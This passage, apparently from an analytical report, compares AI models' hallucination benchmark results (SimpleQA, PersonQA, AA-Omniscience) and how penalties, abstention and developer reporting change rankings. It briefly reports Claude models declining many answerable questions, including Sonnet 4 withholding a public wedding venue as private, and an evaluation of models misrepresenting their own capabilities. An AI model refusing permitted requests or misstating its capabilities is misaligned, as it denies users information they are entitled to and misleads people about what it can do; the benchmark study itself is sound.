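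PersonQA results are also hard to compare across system cards. OpenAI warns that its figures for models already in use come from their latest versions, and between December and April o1's accuracy fell by eight points and its error rate by four. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* by OpenAI (2025) also appears to mislabel a row, since it gives GPT-4o an accuracy of 28% and an error rate of 52%, exactly the December card's figures for GPT-4o-mini. That row puts GPT-4.5's accuracy 50 points above GPT-4o's, but the December figures suggest a gain of 28 points.

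### OpenAI's tests of Claude 4

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models. In *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*, OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. None of the models could use a browser in the two hallucination tests.

One test took facts about real people, such as their dates of birth, spouses and doctoral advisers, from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into prompts such as requests for a short biography. A single wrong detail made the whole response count as a hallucination. The Claude models had very low error rates but declined to answer far more often. o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct responses, but also more false ones. Opus 4 replied that it had no reliable information about the nineteenth-century sculptor Sarah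 Fisher Ames, while o3 wrote a biography of her that OpenAI counted as correct. OpenAI judged GPT-4o the best of the six models, and both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't reason before answering, did better than o3 and o4-mini.

The two developers' models differed more on the other test, SimpleQA. OpenAI's models tried almost every question and gave more right answers, but also many more wrong ones. Across the two tests, the Claude models declined as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI concluded that the Claude models were aware of their uncertainty but that declining so often made them less useful.

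OpenAI also found that o3 and the two Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers. The Claude models were therefore about as reliable as o3 on the questions they answered, even though they declined many others. A model that could answer as many questions correctly as o3, and that declined mainly the ones it would get wrong, would have had a better ratio. So either the Claude models could answer fewer questions correctly than o3, or they declined too many that they would have got right.

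If a right answer earns one point, two models with the same ratio of right to wrong answers tie when the penalty for a wrong answer equals that ratio. The model that attempts more questions leads at lower penalties and trails at higher ones. In OpenAI's April card, o3 had 49 right answers for every 51 wrong ones, a ratio close to 1. o3 should therefore lead the Claude models when the penalty is clearly below 1 and trail them when it is clearly above 1. They should be close on the net score, which uses a penalty of exactly 1.

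Privacy concerns, as well as uncertainty, could lead to a refusal. Sonnet 4 declined to name the building where an Indian YouTuber had married, because it considered the detail private, although the venue was public knowledge and Opus 4 named it correctly. Refusals also varied by subject. Both Claude models declined about a third of the history questions, while on music Opus 4 declined 62% and Sonnet 4 declined 81%. Sonnet 4 was also less accurate on the music questions it did answer, getting a quarter of them right compared with half for Opus 4.

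### Seven models in the GPT-5 system card

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as a family of models. gpt-5-main answers quickly, gpt-5-thinking reasons before answering, and gpt-5-thinking-mini and gpt-5-thinking-nano are smaller reasoning models. In the system card, OpenAI compared these four models with three earlier ones on SimpleQA, without web access. The abstention rates and net scores below are calculated from the card's rounded percentages.

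| Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% (1st) | 40% (3rd) | 5% | 15 (1st) |
| o3 | 54% (2nd) | 46% (4th) | 0% | 8 (2nd) |
| gpt-5-main | 46% (3rd) | 47% (5th) | 7% | −1 (3rd) |
| GPT-4o | 44% (4th) | 52% (6th) | 4% | −8 (5th) |
| o4-mini | 24% (5th) | 75% (7th) | 1% | −51 (7th) |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% (6th) | 26% (1st) | 52% | −4 (4th) |
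| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% (7th) | 31% (2nd) | 58% | −20 (6th) |

gpt-5-thinking beats o3 on all three measures. Its one-point lead on accuracy could be chance, since two runs of a test with 4,326 questions can easily differ by that much. The six-point difference in error rate is too large to explain that way. Almost all of it comes from gpt-5-thinking declining 5% of the questions where o3 declined none. gpt-5-main likewise beats its predecessor GPT-4o on all three measures.

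The small models' ranks depend most on the measure used. gpt-5-thinking-mini and gpt-5-thinking-nano have the two lowest accuracies but also the two lowest error rates. On net score, gpt-5-thinking-mini overtakes GPT-4o, which has twice as many right answers, and gpt-5-thinking-nano overtakes o4-mini. The top three models are in the same order on accuracy and net score because none of them abstains much. gpt-5-thinking, which has the most right answers, therefore ranks first on net score, but it ranks third on error rate, where gpt-5-thinking-mini is first.

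The shift towards abstention was mostly confined to the small reasoning models. When the larger GPT-5 models did not answer correctly, they still usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. gpt-5-thinking had an AA hallucination rate of 89%, compared with 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 35% for gpt-5-thinking-nano.

The comparison with o3 also depends on the date of the figures. In April, OpenAI reported an accuracy of 49% and an error rate of 51% for o3. In August, it reported 54% and 46%. Between the two reports, o4-mini's accuracy rose from 20% to 24% and its error rate fell from 79% to 75%. OpenAI again warned that figures for live models come from their latest versions. Comparing gpt-5-thinking's August result with o3's April result gives a gain of six points in accuracy, but the August figures for both models show a gain of one point.

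OpenAI's documents sometimes report different scores for the same model, and some of these differences are as large as the gaps between models. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of test code and results that the company updated until July 2025, lists an accuracy of 42.6% for o1, while the system cards list 47%. It also lists three dated versions of GPT-4o, all between 38.8% and 40.1%, while the GPT-5 system card lists 44% for GPT-4o. OpenAI notes in *simple-evals* that results are sensitive to prompt wording. When models differ by five points or less, it is safest to compare scores from the same table.

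### Does reasoning make a model abstain more?

OpenAI suggested in 2024 that reasoning helps a model recognise what it doesn't know, which fits the first reasoning models but not the later ones. Among the small reasoning models, o1-mini abstained on 29% of SimpleQA questions in autumn 2024, o3-mini on 5% in February 2025, o4-mini on 1% in April, and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 52% in August. Among the larger ones, o1 abstained on 9%, o3 on none and gpt-5-thinking on 5%. gpt-5-main, which answers without long reasoning, abstained slightly more than gpt-5-thinking.

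These models differ in many ways besides reasoning, so a better test is to vary how long the same model reasons. OpenAI lists its models' SimpleQA accuracy at low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. In that order, o3 scored 49.4%, 49.4% and 48.6%, and o4-mini scored 20.2%, 20.2% and 19.3%. o3-mini gained less than one point between low and high. Longer reasoning evidently did not help these models recall more facts. OpenAI does not list error rates, so the results do not show whether the models abstained more or less with longer reasoning.

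*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested other models and found that longer reasoning made some hallucinate less and others more. Grok-3 mini, from Elon Musk's company xAI, hallucinated less on SimpleQA when it reasoned for longer, but 93.1% of the improved responses were abstentions rather than correct answers. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an openly available model, also hallucinated less, and abstentions made up 88.8% of its improved responses. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b gave more wrong answers with more reasoning, and 95.0% of the new ones were on questions it had declined at the lower setting. Extra reasoning thus changed the error rate mainly by changing how many questions each model attempted.

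Training most likely explains the difference in direction. After the tests with Anthropic, OpenAI suggested that the models struggled without a browser because their developers had optimised them for use with one. A model that can normally look up a fact needs little training in declining to answer. For GPT-5, by contrast, OpenAI worked on reducing hallucinations when the model relies on its own knowledge, because many developers use its models without web access. It also gave gpt-5-thinking impossible tasks, such as tasks with broken tools or a missing image, and rewarded it for reporting that it could not complete them. On AbstentionBench, a test that includes unanswerable and badly specified questions, gpt-5-thinking recognised 53% of the cases in which it should abstain, compared with 44% for o3.

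That account doesn't explain why gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on ten times as many SimpleQA questions as gpt-5-thinking. Both models came out of the same project and learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The smaller model's narrower knowledge justified more abstentions, but o4-mini had similar accuracy and answered almost every question.

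## Who leads when many developers' models take the same test?

SimpleQA is a poor basis for comparing developers because of how OpenAI selected its questions. AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis launched on 16 November 2025, gives every developer's models the same questions and prompt. Over the following year the lead changed several times, and on most dates the model with the most right answers did not have the best net score.

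### How AA-Omniscience works

Software built on OpenAI's GPT-5 writes AA-Omniscience's questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, and people review them. The test launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose fields in which people increasingly use language models and which together account for 44% of US wages. The examples in the test's grading instructions include which county contained a farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case and which version of the programming library NumPy introduced a certain option, whereas SimpleQA has questions about television series and awards.

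The software also revises and filters its own questions. When one question asked which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law, the software narrowed it by adding the court and the year, 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python documentation was last edited, because that tests knowledge of the source rather than the subject. Jackson and colleagues then tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the set was hard enough. They warn that questions worded by GPT-5 may favor OpenAI's models. SimpleQA probably put those models at a disadvantage. The questions are all in English, and many draw on American and British sources.

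Models take the test closed-book. The prompt gives the topic and instructs the model to answer without an explanation and to make it clear if it does not know or needs more context, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The prompt does not specify how many points a wrong answer loses.

Jackson and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort the responses into the test's four grades. They chose it from four language models because its grades agreed best with those of human graders. They publish accuracy, the AA hallucination rate and the net score, and treat the net score as the main result.

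Each model answers the full set once. When Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times, the net score had a standard deviation below 0.005. That is presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, so it would be less than half a point on the published scale. The choice of questions adds more uncertainty. With 6,000 questions, the sampling error in a net score is about one point, so a lead of a point or less is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

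### A different leader on each measure

Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models for the launch. The table shows four of them. Error rates and net scores are calculated from the published percentages, except for Claude 4.1 Opus's net score, which Jackson and colleagues give as 4.8.

| Model | Developer | Accuracy | AA hallucination rate | Error rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 |
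| GPT-5 (high) | OpenAI | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Anthropic | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Anthropic | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |

Grok 4 led on accuracy, just ahead of GPT-5. Claude 4.1 Opus led on net score. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest AA hallucination rate, which Jackson and colleagues gave as 26% in the paper and as both 26% and 28% in their launch post. Only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 had net scores above zero. The other 33 models gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

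Grok 4 and GPT-5 had nearly the same accuracy, but GPT-5 gave ten more wrong answers per 100 questions, so even a very small penalty for wrong answers puts Grok 4 clearly ahead. Claude 4.1 Opus gave three fewer right answers than Grok 4 and eight fewer wrong ones, and it overtakes Grok 4 at a penalty of about 0.4. Haiku gave less than half as many right answers as Claude 4.1 Opus and overtakes it only at about 2.1. Among these four models, Grok 4 leads below about 0.4, Claude 4.1 Opus from there to about 2.1, and Haiku above that.

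The order also varied by field. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. The smaller Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. A test with a different mix of subjects could therefore have produced a different overall order, even with the same penalty.

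Jackson and colleagues also compared results with model size, for models whose size is public. Larger models were more accurate but did not consistently have lower AA hallucination rates. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which by then scored well below the leading models on most other tests, had a better net score than the larger Kimi K2 models from the Chinese company Moonshot, because its AA hallucination rate was only 51%. A developer can apparently add knowledge by building a bigger model, but whether the model abstains when it doesn't know the answer depends on something else, most likely its training.

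### Gemini 3 Pro: first place with an 88% hallucination rate

Claude 4.1 Opus held the lead for two days. On 18 November, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) ranked Google's new model first on both net score and accuracy, with an AA hallucination rate of 88%. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that the model had a net score of 13 and led Grok 4 on accuracy by 14 points.

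Gemini 3 Pro's net score of 13 and AA hallucination rate of 88% together imply an accuracy of about 54%. Out of every 100 questions, it answered about 54 correctly and 41 wrongly, and it abstained or gave a partially correct answer on the other 5. The net score is the 54 correct answers minus the 41 wrong ones, and the hallucination rate is the 41 wrong answers as a share of the 46 that were not correct. When Gemini 3 Pro did not answer correctly, it nearly always gave a wrong answer rather than a partially correct one or an abstention, but it answered correctly far more often than any other model.

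Per 100 questions, Claude 4.1 Opus gave about 18 fewer right answers than Gemini 3 Pro and 10 fewer wrong ones, so it finished 8 points behind with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer. It would have overtaken Gemini 3 Pro at a penalty of about 1.9, or somewhere between 1.7 and 2.0 allowing for rounding.

That threshold is far higher than the 0.04 for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, because most of Gemini 3 Pro's additional answers were right. It attempted about 27 more questions per 100 than Claude 4.1 Opus, with a net success rate of roughly 65% on them. Those answers are worth having if an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, but not if it does three times as much.

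Artificial Analysis noted that Gemini 3 Pro led by much more on accuracy than on net score, and attributed the difference to the model's high hallucination rate. Because accuracy rises with model size, it also suggested that Gemini 3 Pro might be much larger than its competitors.

Gemini 3 Pro's AA hallucination rate was also worse than GPT-5's, although its error rate was eight points lower.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro and the standings in March 2026

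Google's next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave far fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro, while its accuracy barely changed. Jackson and colleagues published unrounded results for most models in early March 2026, and exact answer counts can be calculated from them. Of the 6,000 questions, Gemini 3 Pro answered 3,354 correctly and 2,406 incorrectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 3,315 correctly and 1,339 incorrectly.

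The older version had 39 more right answers than the new one, a difference that could easily be chance, and 1,067 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, the two tie when a wrong answer loses 39/1,067 of a point, or about 0.04. The new version looks very slightly worse on accuracy, but its net score more than doubled, from 16 to 33. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported a 38-point fall in the hallucination rate. By the March figures, it fell 41 points, from 91% to 50%.

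The next table lists ten models from the March results in order of accuracy. The last column ranks these ten by net score. Labels such as "high" and "max" refer to how long the model reasons before answering.

| Model | Accuracy | Error rate | AA hallucination rate | Net score | Rank on net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 55.9% | 40.1% | 91% | 15.8 | 2nd |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.3% | 22.3% | 50% | 32.9 | 1st |
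| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.0% | 42.4% | 92% | 11.6 | 5th |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (xhigh) | 51.8% | 41.9% | 87% | 9.9 | 6th |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 46.4% | 32.9% | 61% | 13.5 | 3rd |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 43.8% | 44.8% | 80% | −1.0 | 9th |
| Grok 4 | 41.4% | 37.6% | 64% | 3.8 | 7th |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (max) | 40.0% | 27.7% | 46% | 12.4 | 4th |
| GLM-5 | 26.9% | 24.9% | 34% | 2.0 | 8th |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 17.4% | 21.7% | 26% | −4.2 | 10th |

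Claude Sonnet 4.6 rises from eighth on accuracy to fourth on net score, and GPT-5.2 falls from sixth to ninth. GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, passes GPT-5.2 even though its accuracy is 17 percentage points lower. GLM-5 leads only when the penalty is above about 0.85, which is fairly heavy. The reversal between the two Gemini versions doesn't depend on such a heavy penalty.

The March results also include two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5 mini (the API name for gpt-5-thinking-mini). At their high reasoning settings, o4-mini gave 1,478 right answers and 3,623 wrong ones, while GPT-5 mini gave 1,437 right and 2,468 wrong. They tie at a penalty of 0.035 per wrong answer, almost the same as on SimpleQA, and GPT-5 mini leads at any higher penalty. So another organisation, using different questions and a prompt that recommends abstaining when unsure, found nearly the same reversal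 as OpenAI.

Several older models scored higher in March than in November. Accuracy rose from 39% to 41% for both Grok 4 and GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro's net score rose from 13 to 16. Corrected questions or a change in grading would explain a rise across several developers' models, so small differences between dates are not good evidence that the models changed.

The March list of the lowest hallucination rates also begins with Claude 4.1 Opus and its predecessor, Claude 4 Opus, both at 0%, but these zeros are probably missing values. Neither model appears in the detailed figures for accuracy or hallucination rate. A true 0% would also mean neither model gave a wrong answer in 6,000 questions, whereas Claude 4.1 Opus's rate at launch was 48%. The lowest credible rate in March was 25%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku without reasoning.

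### One model, several places in the ranking

Artificial Analysis lists a model separately for each reasoning setting it tests, and the setting can matter as much as the choice of model. The counts below come from the March results.

| Model and change of setting | Right answers | Wrong answers | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, medium to xhigh | 2,264 to 2,628 | 2,263 to 2,688 | 0.0 to −1.0 |
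| GPT-5 mini, medium to high | 1,332 to 1,437 | 1,979 to 2,468 | −10.8 to −17.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no reasoning to max | 2,709 to 2,783 | 2,501 to 1,973 | 3.5 to 13.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low to high | 2,824 to 3,354 | 2,695 to 2,406 | 2.2 to 15.8 |

With more reasoning, both OpenAI models attempted more questions. GPT-5.2 gave 364 more right answers and 425 more wrong ones, so its accuracy rose but its net score fell. GPT-5 mini added nearly five wrong answers for each new right one. Claude Opus 4.6 gained hardly any right answers but gave 528 fewer wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro improved on both counts.

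Unlike GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, o3 and o4-mini did not become more accurate with longer reasoning in OpenAI's SimpleQA results. This may be because questions about law or software require more reasoning than questions about names and dates, though differences between the models could also contribute. More reasoning again had mixed effects on abstention, making the OpenAI models more likely to answer and Claude Opus 4.6 more likely to abstain.

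With a penalty above 0.86, GPT-5.2 had a higher net score at medium than at xhigh, so a ranking that includes only each model's highest setting may not show every model's best net score.

### The leaders from launch to November 2026

The table below gives the leader on each measure at seven dates. For the AA hallucination rate, the leader is the model with the lowest rate, and the March entry excludes the two implausible zeros.

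| Date | Net score | Accuracy | AA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | Grok 4, 39% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 13 | Gemini 3 Pro, about 54% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% |
| 4 March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33 | Gemini 3 Pro, 56% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 25% |
| 24 April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Grok 4.20, 17% |
| 18 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 43 | Claude Fable 5, 65% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
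| 5 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
| 1 November 2026 (new version of the test) | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

The same model led on both net score and accuracy at only two of the seven dates, and no model ever led on all three measures.

GPT-5.5 is the clearest example from the spring of a model whose rank depends on the scoring. In April, Jackson and colleagues listed it first on accuracy with 57% but third on net score with 20, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro with 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 26. A net score of 20 means that GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of the questions wrong, which is 86% of the 43% it did not answer correctly. Compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, it gave about 2 more right answers per 100 questions and 15 more wrong ones, so a penalty of roughly 0.1 points per wrong answer is enough to put Gemini ahead.

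GPT-5.5's AA hallucination rate was slightly higher than GPT-5's 82% in March, but its error rate was 12 points lower because it answered many more questions correctly, not because it abstained more readily.

The AA hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell, rose and then fell again. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, abstained much more than GPT-5. In the March results it gave 184 fewer right answers and 1,002 fewer wrong ones than GPT-5, for a net score of 5.6 against −8.1, and its hallucination rate was 51%. The rate went back up to 80% with GPT-5.2 and reached 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51% at the highest reasoning setting and that its accuracy was 4 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Because GPT-6 Astra gave more right answers and about half as many wrong ones, it scores higher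 than GPT-5.6 Sol at every penalty.

Grok 4.20 led on the AA hallucination rate in April with 17%. Whatever its accuracy, it gave wrong answers to at most about 17% of all the questions, fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 22%. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, led in August and September with 1%, because it almost never gave a wrong answer when it could abstain.

In August, Jackson and colleagues ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first on both net score and accuracy. Its figures imply an error rate of about 22% and an AA hallucination rate of about 63%. Like Gemini 3 Pro, it led on net score more by answering correctly than by abstaining, but it gave about half as many wrong answers. Its entry lists Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback, so some of the answers may have come from that model.

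In September, Jackson and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the top net score, 44. Its one-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 was within the margin of error. Claude Fable 5.1 had higher accuracy, so it would have been ahead at any penalty clearly below 1. Jackson and colleagues listed the same leaders on 16 September.

### Version 1.1 and three leaders again

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new set has 3,000 questions, half as many as before. The company removed questions so easy that they no longer separated current models, as well as the 600 it had published with the first version. It also added new questions and revised existing ones that were ambiguous or contained errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the answers.

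Scores from the two versions are not comparable. Most models score lower on version 1.1 because the easy questions are gone, though Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46 on the new version and 43 on the old one. The rise in the top net score from 44 to 54 between September and November therefore reflects both a change of model and a change of test. Version 1.1 also has half as many questions, which makes sampling error about 40% larger for a model with the same results.

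Developers could train on published questions, which would raise scores on those questions but not on the private ones. There was little sign of this when version 1.1 appeared. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between net scores on its public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points.

On 1 November 2026, each measure had a different leader. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest AA hallucination rate, 4%, with Gemini 4 Carbon second at 11%. The lists do not include Claude Fable 5.2, and they predate GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November.

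Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy was too low for the top three, but its other two scores imply that it was about 59%, with an error rate of just under 5%. Claude Fable 5.1's error rate was about 22%. Gemini 4 Carbon was therefore right on roughly 93% of the questions it attempted, compared with 76% for Claude Fable 5.1, which attempted many more.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
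|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 56 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon change places at an estimated penalty of roughly 0.5. The calculation gives 0.54, but because the published scores are rounded, the value could be anywhere from just under 0.5 to 0.6. Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 27 more questions per 100 than Gemini 4 Carbon, and by this estimate about 35% of the additional answers, counted net, were right. That share is much lower than it was for Gemini 3 Pro's additional answers in November 2025.

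Gemini 4 Argon's position is less certain, because neither its accuracy nor its net score is among the leading figures. Since its net score was no higher than Claude Fable 5.1's 46, its accuracy can't have been much above 48%. It gave very few wrong answers, but Gemini 4 Carbon also gave few and had at least 10 more right answers per 100 questions. Although Argon's AA hallucination rate was less than half of Carbon's, Argon would overtake Carbon only if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 4 or more.

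### The weights in the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis also combines nine tests into an overall ranking called the Intelligence Index. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of version 5.0.1, with accuracy counting for 10% of the index and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the AA hallucination rate) for 5%. The index doesn't use AA-Omniscience's net score.

Accuracy has twice the weight of the non-hallucination rate, but the models differ much more in their hallucination rates. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 6.8 points for its accuracy of 68% and 1.6 for its non-hallucination rate of about 31%, for a total of 8.4 on this part of the index. Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 5.9 points for accuracy and 4.4 for its non-hallucination rate of 89%, for a total of 10.3, about 2 points more than Claude Fable 5.1.

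The effect of one more answer on the index depends on the results a model already has, because the AA hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator. The index's two components therefore do not act like a fixed penalty for errors. At Gemini 4 Carbon's level, answering instead of abstaining raises the index, on average, when the chance of being right is above about 58%, slightly higher than the 50% threshold for the net score.

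The same calculation gives an odd result for Claude Fable 5.1. Suppose that, in every 100 questions, it had correctly answered one more instead of abstaining. Its accuracy would rise from 68% to 69%, adding 0.10 points to the index. But its 22 wrong answers would be out of 31 questions it didn't answer correctly, instead of 32, so its AA hallucination rate would rise from about 69% to 71%, subtracting 0.11 points. By these rounded figures, the extra correct answer would lower its score very slightly. Replacing a wrong answer with a correct one or an abstention would still raise its score.

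## Which figure did each developer put forward?

Artificial Analysis publishes several measures for every model, but most people first learn about a new model from its developer's documents, usually a launch post and a system card or model card. The developer decides which test to report, which measure to use and which models to compare. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues complained that accuracy-only scoreboards dominate model cards as well as leaderboards.

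The largest American developers have put forward different figures. OpenAI first published accuracy and error rate together, and later mainly measures of error. Google introduced a test scored by F-score, then announced its next model with an accuracy figure. Anthropic has named the net score as a primary measure.

### OpenAI: accuracy and errors together, then mostly errors

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4.5, dated 27 February 2025, has two SimpleQA charts, one for accuracy and one for the "hallucination rate", which is the error rate. The last two columns below are calculated from those charts.

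| Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 62.5% | 37.1% | 0.4% | 25 |
| o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0% | −24 |
| o3-mini | 15% | 80.3% | 5% | −65 |

GPT-4.5 was first on both charts, so it leads these four models at any penalty for a wrong answer. OpenAI wrote in the system card that scaling up a model's initial training improves its knowledge of the world and lowers its hallucination rate.

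The launch chart shows GPT-4o with 38.2% accuracy and a 61.8% error rate, which add up to 100%. Wei and colleagues had found the same accuracy, but with 60.8% errors and 1% abstentions. The chart apparently counts abstentions as wrong answers, which makes the error rate one point too high.

Publishing the error rate brought OpenAI some hostile coverage. The news site Futurism wrote that GPT-4.5 was "telling lies" in more than a third of its answers, and that OpenAI was trying to spin this as good news. That proportion is correct for SimpleQA but doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the test's questions are deliberately hard. An accuracy of 62.5% describes the same result and would have made a milder headline.

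The article *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* repeated the system card's apparent mix-up of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on PersonQA, comparing GPT-4.5's 78% with the card's 28% for GPT-4o.

OpenAI again printed both columns in the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, this time for seven models. It also published a chart of errors in real ChatGPT conversations with web browsing, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. There, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's factual claims were wrong, compared with 12.7% of o3's. The chart also gives the average number of correct claims per response, 7.2 for gpt-5-thinking and 7.7 for o3. Like accuracy on SimpleQA, this average shows whether a model made fewer errors only by saying less. The drop in correct claims from o3 to gpt-5-thinking was small compared with the drop in errors.

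By the following spring, OpenAI had changed its approach. The hallucination section of its *GPT-5.5 System Card*, published on 23 April 2026, describes only one test, which uses conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI chose them to concentrate on cases where mistakes were harming users, and notes that they are not a representative sample. It found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI's explanation for the gap is that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response.

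For example, suppose a model makes ten claims per response, and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. About 40% of its responses will contain at least one error. If a new model lowers that chance to 3.9% but makes 13 claims per response, the share is still about 40%. OpenAI had given a similar explanation for o3's high error rate on PersonQA a year earlier.

That section includes neither SimpleQA nor any other closed-book test. On one such test, AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model in April, at 57%, but came third on net score. Citing both results, the newsletter writer Zieminski warned that GPT-5.5 almost never admits when it doesn't know an answer. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI did report that a check on representative ChatGPT prompts suggested GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than its predecessor, though the company suspected that its process for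 removing personal details had caused false alarms.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model, focused on the reduction in errors. According to Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, the company reported that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. The reduction was 37.3% on conversations that users had flagged for errors. These percentages do not show how many correct claims the model made or how often it declined to answer.

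OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) has the same gap. Its hallucination section again uses flagged conversations, and measures whether a response contains any error and whether it repeats the particular error the user had flagged. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at the fastest settings. Both measures count errors, so a model could improve on either by making fewer claims. The 2025 chart also counted correct claims, which guarded against this.

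OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark" (lower is better). The benchmark probably tests whether a model misrepresents its own capabilities, rather than its factual knowledge. It appears among the alignment results, and the post also describes an evaluation in which Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its capabilities. The ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 is 2.9, so the two passages very likely describe the same test. Comparing the 4.2% with GPT-4.5's 37.1% would therefore mean comparing false statements about a model's own abilities with wrong answers to trivia questions.

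OpenAI still relies heavily on tests that give no credit for abstaining in its launch tables. It lists GPT-6 Astra's scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Both were among the nine such tests in the survey by Kalai and colleagues. They had argued that adding a few hallucination tests would achieve little unless the main tests changed too.

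In November 2026, OpenAI presented its next models as "a new standard for professional work". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has sections on professional documents, computer use, coding, cybersecurity, safety and price, but none on factual knowledge. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, contrasted the models' strong benchmark results with developers' complaints, including one that the hallucination rate had risen.

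### Google: an F-score for the test, accuracy for the launch

In September 2025, Google published SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of OpenAI's test. Google used it for the factual accuracy figure in its next big launch, so how the test was built matters when judging that figure.

Haas and colleagues started with SimpleQA's 4,326 questions and kept only one per source page, which left 3,095. They then removed questions that were close to each other in meaning or wording, leaving 2,664. Next they dropped 809 questions with sources on sites whose publishers restrict use by AI developers. They made the remaining cuts to balance the topics and answer types and to remove doubtful questions and some easy ones.

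When they had to choose between questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. This spreads the disadvantage of adversarial selection over three developers instead of one.

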